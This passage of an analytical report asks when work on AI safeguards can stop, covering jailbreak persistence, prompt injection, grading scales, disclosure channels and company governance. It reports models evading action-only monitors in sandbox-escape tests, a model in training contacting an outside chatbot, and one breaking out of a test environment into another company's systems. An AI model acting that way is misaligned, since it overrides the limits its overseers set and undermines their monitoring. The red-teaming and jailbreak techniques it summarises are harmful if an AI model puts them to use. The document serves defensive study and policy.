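Even the narrower claim covers only one way of misusing an open model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that these defences assume harmful behaviour has to come from fine-tuning. They tried well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning, and success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Tamirisa and colleagues had explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their claim, so this doesn't refute it, but an attacker will use whichever method works. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes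 the same argument and adds that the alternatives can require far fewer resources than retraining a model.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) applied six fine-tuning defences to several models and found that the protection weakens as training continues. Some of the defences were adapted versions, so not all of the results are direct evidence against the original methods.

Filtering, which leaves dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it afterwards, looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained this way resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological-threat material, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest advance so far but still considers the barriers "frighteningly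 low". It also argues that if another AI can do the engineering needed to get around a safeguard, the safeguard only adds to the attacker's costs.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model can quickly learn information that was entirely excluded from its training data, by constructing a case where a model recovers such material in a single step. The case is artificial and doesn't overturn *Deep Ignorance*'s measurements, but it means that a developer has to measure how fast a filtered model relearns, because a clean training set doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow.

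### "Mitigated" within a month

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT. OpenAI would therefore relax restrictions in most cases and later allow erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). These safeguards protect vulnerable users from the chatbot's own behaviour rather than prevent misuse, but the decision to declare the work done is similar.

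Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, notes that Altman made this claim only a little over a month after OpenAI announced a 120-day plan for new protections. The plan followed reports of users harming themselves and others. Altman mentioned "new tools" but gave no test results and did not define "mitigate".

On October 27, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. It also reported that in its own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. This is a substantial improvement, but the updated model still failed in 9% of the test conversations.

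Whether the October statement was true remains unclear. Five days later, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) described continuing scrutiny of cases people were calling "AI psychosis". In November, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, but these concerned events from before the announcement. Settling the question would require comparing how often users came to harm before and after the changes, which neither OpenAI's test scores nor the lawsuits do. The statement belongs among these cases because Altman made it before OpenAI had published evidence for it, not because anyone has shown it to be false.

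### Spam was never solved

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, said in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* describes two of the methods he had in mind: making senders solve a puzzle that only a person could do, or one that would take a computer too long to do for millions of messages. He also hoped to charge for email, as CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* recalls. His forecast was about methods that hardly anyone was using yet, so there was no test result to examine.

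Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* quotes a Microsoft spokesman's more careful prediction that spam would fall to "a very manageable level". Spam was then about 60% of all email.

By the deadline, spammers had changed their methods. *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) reports that they were sending messages from networks of hijacked computers, which made checks on the sender's identity almost irrelevant, and were varying their text and using images to confuse filters. In *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, Prince (2009) wrote that spam was still a nuisance to companies and consumers. In *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, Cluley compared the prediction with Microsoft's own later report that spam made up 97% of email.

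Yet many people had stopped noticing spam. In *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008), a blogger reports that Gmail caught 19,326 spam messages sent to him in 30 days, let none through and blocked nothing legitimate. His inbox may not be typical, and he adds that Microsoft's mail program was marking his own messages as junk. But a good filter could make a large difference even when most email was spam. If 60% of email is spam, an unfiltered inbox receives 1.5 spam messages for every real one. If 97% is spam, it receives about 32, but a filter that catches 99.9% of them leaves only one for every 31 real messages.

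Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* concluded that whether Gates was wrong depends on what "solved" means. Spammers sent more than ever and no one found a final answer, but filtering became good enough for most users because a missed message wastes only a few seconds. At a 0.1% failure rate, the blogger would have seen about 19 spam messages a month, which is tolerable. It would not be tolerable for an AI safeguard to let through 19 answers a month that each helped someone build a weapon.

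### Why the claims failed

The failures had different causes, and some had more than one:

| Case | Premise that failed or lacked support | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation and the seven image defences | If existing attacks fail, few misleading images exist | Weak testers |
| Twelve language-model defences | New attacks will resemble known ones | Narrow test set, weak testers |
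| TAR and RepNoise | A defence that survives the tested runs will survive similar ones | Narrow test set, claim wider than its evidence |
| Other uses of fine-tuning defences | Attackers will have to fine-tune the model | Claim wider than its evidence |
| ChatGPT and mental health | The serious problems were under control | Claim made before evidence was published |
| Spam | Spammers can't get around identity checks and sending costs | Changed threat |

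The cause matters because the remedies differ. Better testers would have exposed the weakness in defensive distillation within weeks, since outsiders needed only a small change to an existing attack to break it. A more varied test would have caught the problem with TAR. An overly broad claim can easily be corrected by rewriting it, as Tamirisa and colleagues did. No test in January 2004 could have shown how spammers would behave in 2006, so when the threat is likely to change, a developer has to keep checking after release.

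Adaptive testing would have helped in most of the research cases, but only if the testers had studied the defence closely. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had passed what their developers called an adaptive test. A manager reading a test report should therefore ask what the testers changed after their first attacks failed. If they changed nothing, the result is probably weak evidence that the safeguard can withstand attacks designed for it.

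Published reversals also make defences in general look worse than they are. Researchers tend to retest defences they think they can break, and a failed attack seldom becomes a paper. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this bias by reporting every defence they first selected. Athalye and colleagues examined all the defences at one conference that met their criteria, which excluded two with mathematical proofs and one that made a more limited claim. Their result of seven out of nine is fair for that group, but it is a poor estimate for a company's safeguards, which usually have several layers and can be repaired. The public record may make company safeguards look better than they are, because outsiders can't retest most of them.

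## If a safeguard can never be perfect, what replaces stopping?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has proved that no fixed filter can stop every attack. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a mid-2026 essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, his proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI guardrails, the filters and rules around a model. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finitely described set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Adding that statement as an axiom produces a new system with its own unprovable truth. In Vassilev's version, every finite set of guardrails misses some harmful prompt, and adding a rule for that prompt produces a new finite set that misses another.

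One short rule can cover infinitely many requests. For example, a filter that blocks everything is finite and misses nothing. Resilient Cyber's explanation of the result, that people can phrase a request in infinitely many ways while the rules are finite, is therefore incomplete. The proof matters only for filters that also let useful requests through, which are the only filters anyone wants to run.

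Vassilev's proof rules out a perfect fixed filter, but it doesn't show how many attacks a filter misses, how hard they are to find or how much harm they do. The proof would hold even if every missed attack took a million years to find. A developer can therefore still try to make attacks too difficult to be practical, as designers of encryption do.

### Attacks that arrive as fast as repairs

Developers update real guardrails. Majumdar and Chavan show that this helps a great deal, but there may never be a day when the work is complete. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a developer closes one a day in order. On day 50, attack 51 is still open. The developer closes it the next day, when attack 52 is still open. The developer eventually closes every attack, but some attack is open every day.

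Their theorem covers a more realistic case, in which the number of possible attacks is finite at any moment but grows as models accept longer conversations and use more tools. If an attack becomes possible in round *a*, and testers have at least a chance ε of finding it in each round while it remains open, the probability that it is still open in round *t* is at most

(1 − ε)<sup>*t* − *a*</sup>

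This falls towards zero, so the developer eventually closes every attack. For a fixed number of flaws, Majumdar and Chavan could also calculate how long that would take. Here they can guarantee this only for conversations up to a given length. By the time the developer has closed every attack possible in a short conversation, the model may accept much longer conversations.

Suppose 100 new attacks become possible in each round of testing, and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding and closing any given one. They close about 95% of attacks within 300 rounds of their appearing. But each attack stays open for 100 rounds on average, so the number open settles at about 10,000. Running more rounds at the same pace wouldn't reduce that backlog, but the developer could halve it by finding attacks twice as fast or by adding new abilities to the model half as fast.

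The theorem doesn't show that a safeguard must always have an open attack. If new attacks arrive rarely and the developer repairs them quickly, there may be long periods with none. The theorem also guarantees little about how soon an attack will be found, since ε can differ from one attack to another, and an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of discovery per round could stay open for a million rounds. Like the bound for a fixed number of flaws, it assumes that repairs work and last.

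### Prompt injection and the move to limiting damage

Prompt injection (hidden instructions in what an AI agent reads) is the clearest practical case of a problem that developers don't expect to solve completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that nobody may ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending the commands and the data separately. But a language model receives its instructions and the email it is meant to summarise as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them.

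OpenAI reached a similar view the same month in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which covers its web browser with a built-in agent. It compared prompt injection to scams, which it also doesn't expect anyone to solve completely. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for injections that worked on the agent, so that the company could fix them before criminals found them.

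The results from 2026 give little reason to change that view. About a third of attacks still succeeded against the most robust model in the agent-swarm tests when the attacker could use the full budget. According to Resilient Cyber, the software-security organisation OWASP put prompt injection at the top of both its 2023 and 2025 lists of risks to language-model applications, and considers it unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. The defences that held in 2026 were program code and rules about what an agent may do, neither of which needed the model to recognise an attack. Resilient Cyber calls for more of these hard limits, because agents take actions and a probabilistic filter will sometimes let a bad one through.

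Limiting what an agent can do may reduce harm with far less effort than making it harder to fool. Suppose an email assistant reads 10,000 malicious messages a year, 1% of them take control of it, and the assistant can pay out up to $5,000 at a time without asking. If each takeover leads to one payment, the 100 takeovers could cost $500,000. Halving the takeover rate would save $250,000. Lowering the payment limit to $50 would cut the loss to $5,000, even if the model were just as easy to fool. The NCSC similarly recommends that a model handling text from outsiders lose access to its more powerful tools. If the remaining risk is still too high, it suggests not using a language model for the job.

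Such limits make agents less useful. The owner of that assistant would have to approve every payment over $50, and someone who approves twenty a day will probably stop reading the requests. The limits also do little about jailbreaks for weapons information. Reducing an agent's power protects its user, who is usually the victim of a prompt injection. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the developer can't control the harmful answer once it appears on the screen. The developer's remaining options are to control access, watch for misuse and repair jailbreaks quickly.

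### Keeping a finished safeguard working

Maintenance lets a manager move most researchers elsewhere without assuming that the safeguard will stay as good as it was. Some of the work is dull and easy to skip, such as checking that old attacks still fail. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes an old attack that still worked on V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the researchers tested the model for FAR.AI in May, it refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged for 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.

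Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker would lose little by using it. Struppek and colleagues don't know whether DeepSeek had tried to fix the public jailbreak. If DeepSeek had rerun it before release, it would have known the jailbreak still worked. A check after release would have come too late for the copies others had already downloaded.

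Somebody has to run the list of old attacks whenever the model, a classifier or the software around them changes, and has to be able to delay a release when an old attack works. As Majumdar and Chavan point out, a test can stay in a database long after the safeguard has started failing it again.

Maintenance also has to include a search for new attacks, and a developer can damage that search by gradually cutting its budget. Majumdar and Chavan prove that testers will eventually find an attack even if their chance of finding it falls each round, provided that the chances across all rounds add up to infinity. If the total is finite, they may never find it. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a certain jailbreak in its first year, and budget cuts halve that chance every year after. The chances add up to only 20%, and the probability that the team never finds the jailbreak is about 81%.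 A small team with a steady 3% chance each year would be more likely than the shrinking team to have found the jailbreak by the end of the seventh year, and its odds would keep improving after that.

Outside testers can do some of this work. Gray Swan runs its own benchmarks on each new release and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical misuse, about four times the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 6.2% chance on biological misuse, about twice Astra's figure. A developer could use these results to check whether its new model is easier to break than its last one.

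Bug bounties can bring in attacks that neither the developer nor a regular tester would think of, but only while they are open. Someone who finds a jailbreak when no bounty is open may have nobody to report it to. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want bounties to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to look for a specific attack on one product.

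Finally, the developer has to keep enough engineers to make the repairs. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives a developer one month to respond to rising risk, which is no use if everyone who understands the classifier has left. In the example with 100 new attacks per round, each extra round between discovery and repair would leave another 100 attacks open. The developer therefore has good reason to keep two engineers on a safeguard even in months when they have little to repair.

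### What should reopen the work

A new model with new abilities calls for more than maintenance, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. A classifier that was good enough for a model that could only summarise textbooks may not be good enough for one that can troubleshoot a laboratory experiment, because each failure does more harm. New abilities can also make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of a jailbreak that became practical only when models could accept much longer inputs.

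A severe jailbreak should also reopen the work, particularly if it is universal or if fixing it would take more than another round of training. If engineers can block it and close variants within a day, maintenance is probably enough.

A drop in the effort an attack takes is easier to miss, because the jailbreak may be old. In a day or two, Anthropic's automated system found jailbreaks that had taken bounty hunters weeks. A developer that stopped work because an attack took 50 hours of expert time should record that figure and resume work if a program can replace the expert. Otherwise it may keep citing the figure for years after it is out of date.

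The developer should keep a similar record of its assumptions, because an assumption can fail without any attack. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some developers use monitors that read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), newer models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did.

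These tests measure what models can do when told to, so they don't show that models are hiding their reasoning in ordinary use. But a developer that finished a reasoning monitor in 2025 probably assumed that a model would have to write down any complicated plan. That assumption is now much weaker, so the developer should reopen the work even if the monitor has never missed anything. The developer can't simply switch to another method, because AISI found that none can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

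### Grading a jailbreak

A developer needs a way to grade jailbreaks to decide which are severe enough to reopen the work. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks after Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

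Anthropic grades a jailbreak on four factors and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If it takes them no further, the grading stops at CJS-0, as in the earlier Log4Shell example. Breadth is the number of different tasks, targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak works on, and it scores zero if the jailbreak works on only a single software flaw. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the jailbreak.

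Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's own examples of jailbreak ratings. A public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless example of SQL injection, like those in common tutorials, rates CJS-0. Most real reports will fall between the two.

Suppose a researcher spends two months finding a jailbreak that gets a model to look for one type of flaw in web software. The model finds flaws that other tools miss, but half of what it reports is wrong, so the user needs expertise to tell which half. The jailbreak takes skilled prompting and many retries. The researcher reports it in confidence and tells nobody else.

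| Factor | What earns a high score | The invented report | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results with severe consequences | Finds flaws that other tools miss, but half its findings are wrong | Middling |
| Breadth | Works on many tasks and targets | One type of flaw | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works within a try or two | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Low |
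| Discoverability | Already public | Took two months to find and remains confidential | Zero |

This jailbreak would probably rate Low, or Medium at most, so the developer could leave the repair to its maintenance engineers. Suppose that three months later somebody else finds the jailbreak and posts it online with a program that handles the prompting and retries. Discoverability goes from zero to the maximum, and ease of weaponisation rises too. The rating could go up by a level or two even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed, so a developer has to regrade the jailbreaks it hasn't yet repaired.

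Anthropic treats the total as a minimum, so graders can raise the rating but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unrepaired one. In the invented case, one previously unknown flaw in software that most banks use could justify a High rating, even though the jailbreak is narrow and unreliable.

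In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own jailbreak rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its factors as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's capability gain and breadth. The invented jailbreak would at first score middling for gain and low for scope and ease of deployment, and the program posted online would raise the ease score. An industry-wide scale would let companies compare reports, which would be useful even if its factors were no better than Anthropic's.

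Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Its history suggests that a severity score is a poor guide to what needs fixing first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A later system that predicts which flaws attackers will use can give the same protection for about an eighth of the effort. The US government has also stopped setting repair deadlines by CVSS score.

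CVSS went wrong partly because people used a measure of severity as if it were a measure of risk. The same could happen with jailbreaks, because one that works only on a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than one that works on an agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic's factors don't include what the jailbroken model has access to. Resilient Cyber expects the job of adjusting the scores for this to fall to the organisations that use the models, but doubts that most will do it, because most didn't with CVSS.

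### Reports that never arrive

A developer can grade only the jailbreaks it hears about. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that there is often no channel for reporting them. In August 2026 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

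The channels that do exist differ greatly, even within one company. To report a biological jailbreak to Anthropic, a researcher must be accepted into its bounty programme and sign an agreement not to discuss the finding without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing anything, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but isn't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cybersecurity channel soon after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5.

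Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit this kind of programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. When they tried the reporting tools inside Google's product, they could flag a bad answer but couldn't describe the technique that produced it, which an engineer would need to know to fix the problem.

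Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would give it to every attacker, but permanent secrecy prevents researchers from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements don't make clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell more than one of them. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and a company that has advertised its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to understate how serious they are.

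Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and would probably gain influence under a more open system. Barton-Cooper's account is one person's experience. Neither source shows how many serious jailbreaks go unreported, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a way to report them. If it hasn't, a lack of reports is very weak evidence that its safeguard works.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale, and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. Researchers could publish after the companies had a reasonable time to make repairs. Ordinary software has had a similar system since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University began handling reports of security flaws. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released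 FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect and grade reports centrally, and to meet monthly with developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders are gaining an advantage. A government would have more power to make companies respond, but researchers who already fear legal trouble for probing a model might be less willing to report to a government. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Outsiders could use those figures to check whether a company was still maintaining the safeguard after moving its researchers to other work.

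## Who decides to stop, inside companies and among funders?

Inside a company, the decision to stop work on a safeguard could belong to the team that built it, an internal review body, the executives or outside evaluators. In practice, the executives mostly decide, and the others advise, object or inspect. The person who moves researchers off a safeguard may have built it or may have a launch date to meet. A funder makes a narrower decision about whether the next grant would add anything.

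### Reviews and vetoes at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring. During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work with the same classifiers against biological and cyber misuse that the public version will have. Before public release, OpenAI adds testing with automated attacks and, for its most capable models, testing by outsiders.

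The internal stage tests the classifiers before release. It should reveal over-refusal quickly, because staff will complain when the model won't help them, but it can't show much about how the classifiers handle determined attackers, since few employees will try to get help building a weapon.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, company leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group therefore can't block a release on its own. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan formally gave an internal governance body more power by allowing general release only after that body had approved a safety case, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

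OpenAI has proposed stricter rules for training than for release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for a structured safety document before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and being scored. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The document then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any one of whom can stop the run.

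At OpenAI, one objection can stop a training run, but leadership can overrule the advisory group on a release. Extending this veto to releases would probably do more to make the company's reviews independent than adding another layer of advice. Even then, only employees would hold vetoes, and a head of research usually wants the run to finish. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and it was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

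Whoever has the right to stop something must also be able to do so in time. On September 20, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay still depends mostly on how soon someone is willing to give that order.

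### Anthropic grades its own goals

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) hopes the list will be a "forcing function" that makes teams across the company cooperate. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it can't meet it. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see an unredacted version. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose part of its board.

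Anthropic's current safeguards goal, due on January 1, 2027, is a system that investigates misuse across many users and conversations with little or no human involvement. It will start with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. The public version of the goal requires the investigations to be "effective" but sets no minimum share of attacks that the system must find, so Anthropic will have a lot of room to decide whether it has succeeded.

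Anthropic closes each goal with a dated note, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old versions. These are four of the results:

| Goal | Original target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks better than bounty hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Declared complete on October 6, 2026 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, with no goal to follow it |
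| Inventory and costs of extreme security practices | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 so that staff could do other security work, then "broadly achieved" |
| Check that training matches Claude's published principles | October 1, 2026 | Retired, with less red-teaming than Anthropic had intended |

The notes are fairly candid, and Anthropic wrote down its test for the first goal in February, eight months before it announced the result. That is much better than choosing a test afterwards. But Anthropic also ran and graded the test. The stated purpose was to stay ahead of attackers such as state-sponsored teams, which is harder than beating a few hundred bounty hunters. Success also meant that Anthropic had found stronger attacks on its own classifiers, which is a reason to do more work on them even though the goal has been met.

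The last goal in the table includes a clear decision to stop. Anthropic had been checking a sample of its training data against Claude's principles, and found nothing that its existing reviews hadn't already caught. It no longer runs the check routinely. A later rerun on another sample again found nothing. This is a sensible way to retire a check, although Anthropic had designed this one to find only inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect.

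The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. A change in April 2026 partly addresses this objection. According to Anthropic, the Trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approves the reviewers. Anthropic still grades the roadmap itself, and it says in the roadmap that it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

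### When the builders or the calendar set the bar

The people who built a safeguard know its weaknesses best, so a review without them would be poor. But they would be judging their own work, which can bias them toward calling it finished. A team whose jobs depend on the safeguard can also have the opposite bias, and may never report that it is good enough.

A launch date puts pressure on a company to stop testing. A sales manager can calculate the cost of another three weeks of testing, while the harm it might prevent would mostly fall on people outside the company. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". He may have been right, since a program can run in a day what once took testers weeks, but outsiders can't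 easily tell whether a faster review is also less thorough.

Companies sometimes accept delays to improve security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI paused a major training run and tightened security in its research systems, which caused significant costs and delays. It did so after one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that OpenAI will accept such costs and delays after a public failure, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept them to prevent one.

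Dissent inside the company also depends on who is left to dissent, and a dissent report is only useful if its author expects to keep the job after writing it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. In October the company fired three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told its oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI accuses the three of breaking policies on sensitive information and says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute that account.

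### What outside reviewers can change

Outsiders have more access than they did a year ago. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocol covers how to settle disputes, when the assessors may publish, and how they disclose conflicts of interest. The pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

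The rules on conflicts of interest matter because few people do this work and they move between the same organisations. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also sits on METR's board. Neither fact is evidence of bad behaviour, but the reviewer a company chooses will often be a former colleague of someone on its staff.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement carries out a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. Unlike a financial auditor, who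 has detailed rules to apply, an auditor of a jailbreak classifier has mostly the company's own documents.

The companies seem to accept that this is a gap. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how to fund embedded evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Funding is probably the hardest of these to settle, because an evaluator who relies on one company for most of its income can't easily afford to fail that company's safeguard.

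So far, outside review has given companies more information but has mostly left the decisions with them. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI's testers reported. But Gleave says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that one developer will treat a universal jailbreak as its highest priority while another replies that fixing such problems isn't on its roadmap. The clearest case of an outsider overruling a company on a release is the US government's order against Fable 5 in June, which came from officials with legal power, not from an evaluator.

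### What a funder's next grant adds

Philanthropic funders often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, multiplies the three:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in funding) × (percentage increase in funding ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done by each extra dollar. Splitting that figure into factors shows where a funder might be wrong. Suppose two problems are equally important, and a 1% increase in funding would solve the same share of either. A grant of $1 million raises spending by 0.5% in a field that already gets $200 million a year, and by 20% in a field that gets $5 million. The grant should therefore do 40 times as much good in the smaller field. But if that field is small because nobody has any promising ideas, the assumption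 that the two problems are equally tractable is wrong, and so is the estimate that the grant would do 40 times as much good there.

A funder of safeguards also has to ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway. If a grant produces a cheaper classifier that a developer would have built six months later, the grant has only made the classifier available six months sooner. Like a company, the funder compares the cost and benefit of the next dollar, but it also has to subtract what others would have done. Companies have strong reasons to protect their own products, but much less reason to pay for safeguards on open-weight models they don't sell, tests that might embarrass them, or research they would have to share with competitors.

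### GARD and TrojAI ended on schedule

Governments often set an end date for a research programme at the start, which avoids the question of when to stop. Two American programmes covered problems similar to jailbreaks.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Most defences at the time countered particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that would hold against broad classes of attack. It also wanted a theory of why models are so easy to fool and a better way of testing them. It described these aims without setting a failure rate to reach. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team from 2020 on a four-year contract. The team started with systems that detect objects in pictures, and tried to add checks that the detections were consistent across space and time.

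GARD's most lasting products were testing tools. By the end of 2021, its researchers had released a platform for testing defences against attacks, a library of attacks and defences, a set of photographs containing deceptive patches, and teaching material. As GARD closed in 2024, DARPA was passing the programme's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

The problem remained unsolved. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the best-known defence of 2018 classified 47% of attacked images correctly. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and estimated that people would manage about 90%. That is progress, but a system that misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images isn't safe to leave unsupervised in a vehicle. The retest that broke twelve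 language-model defences came a year later.

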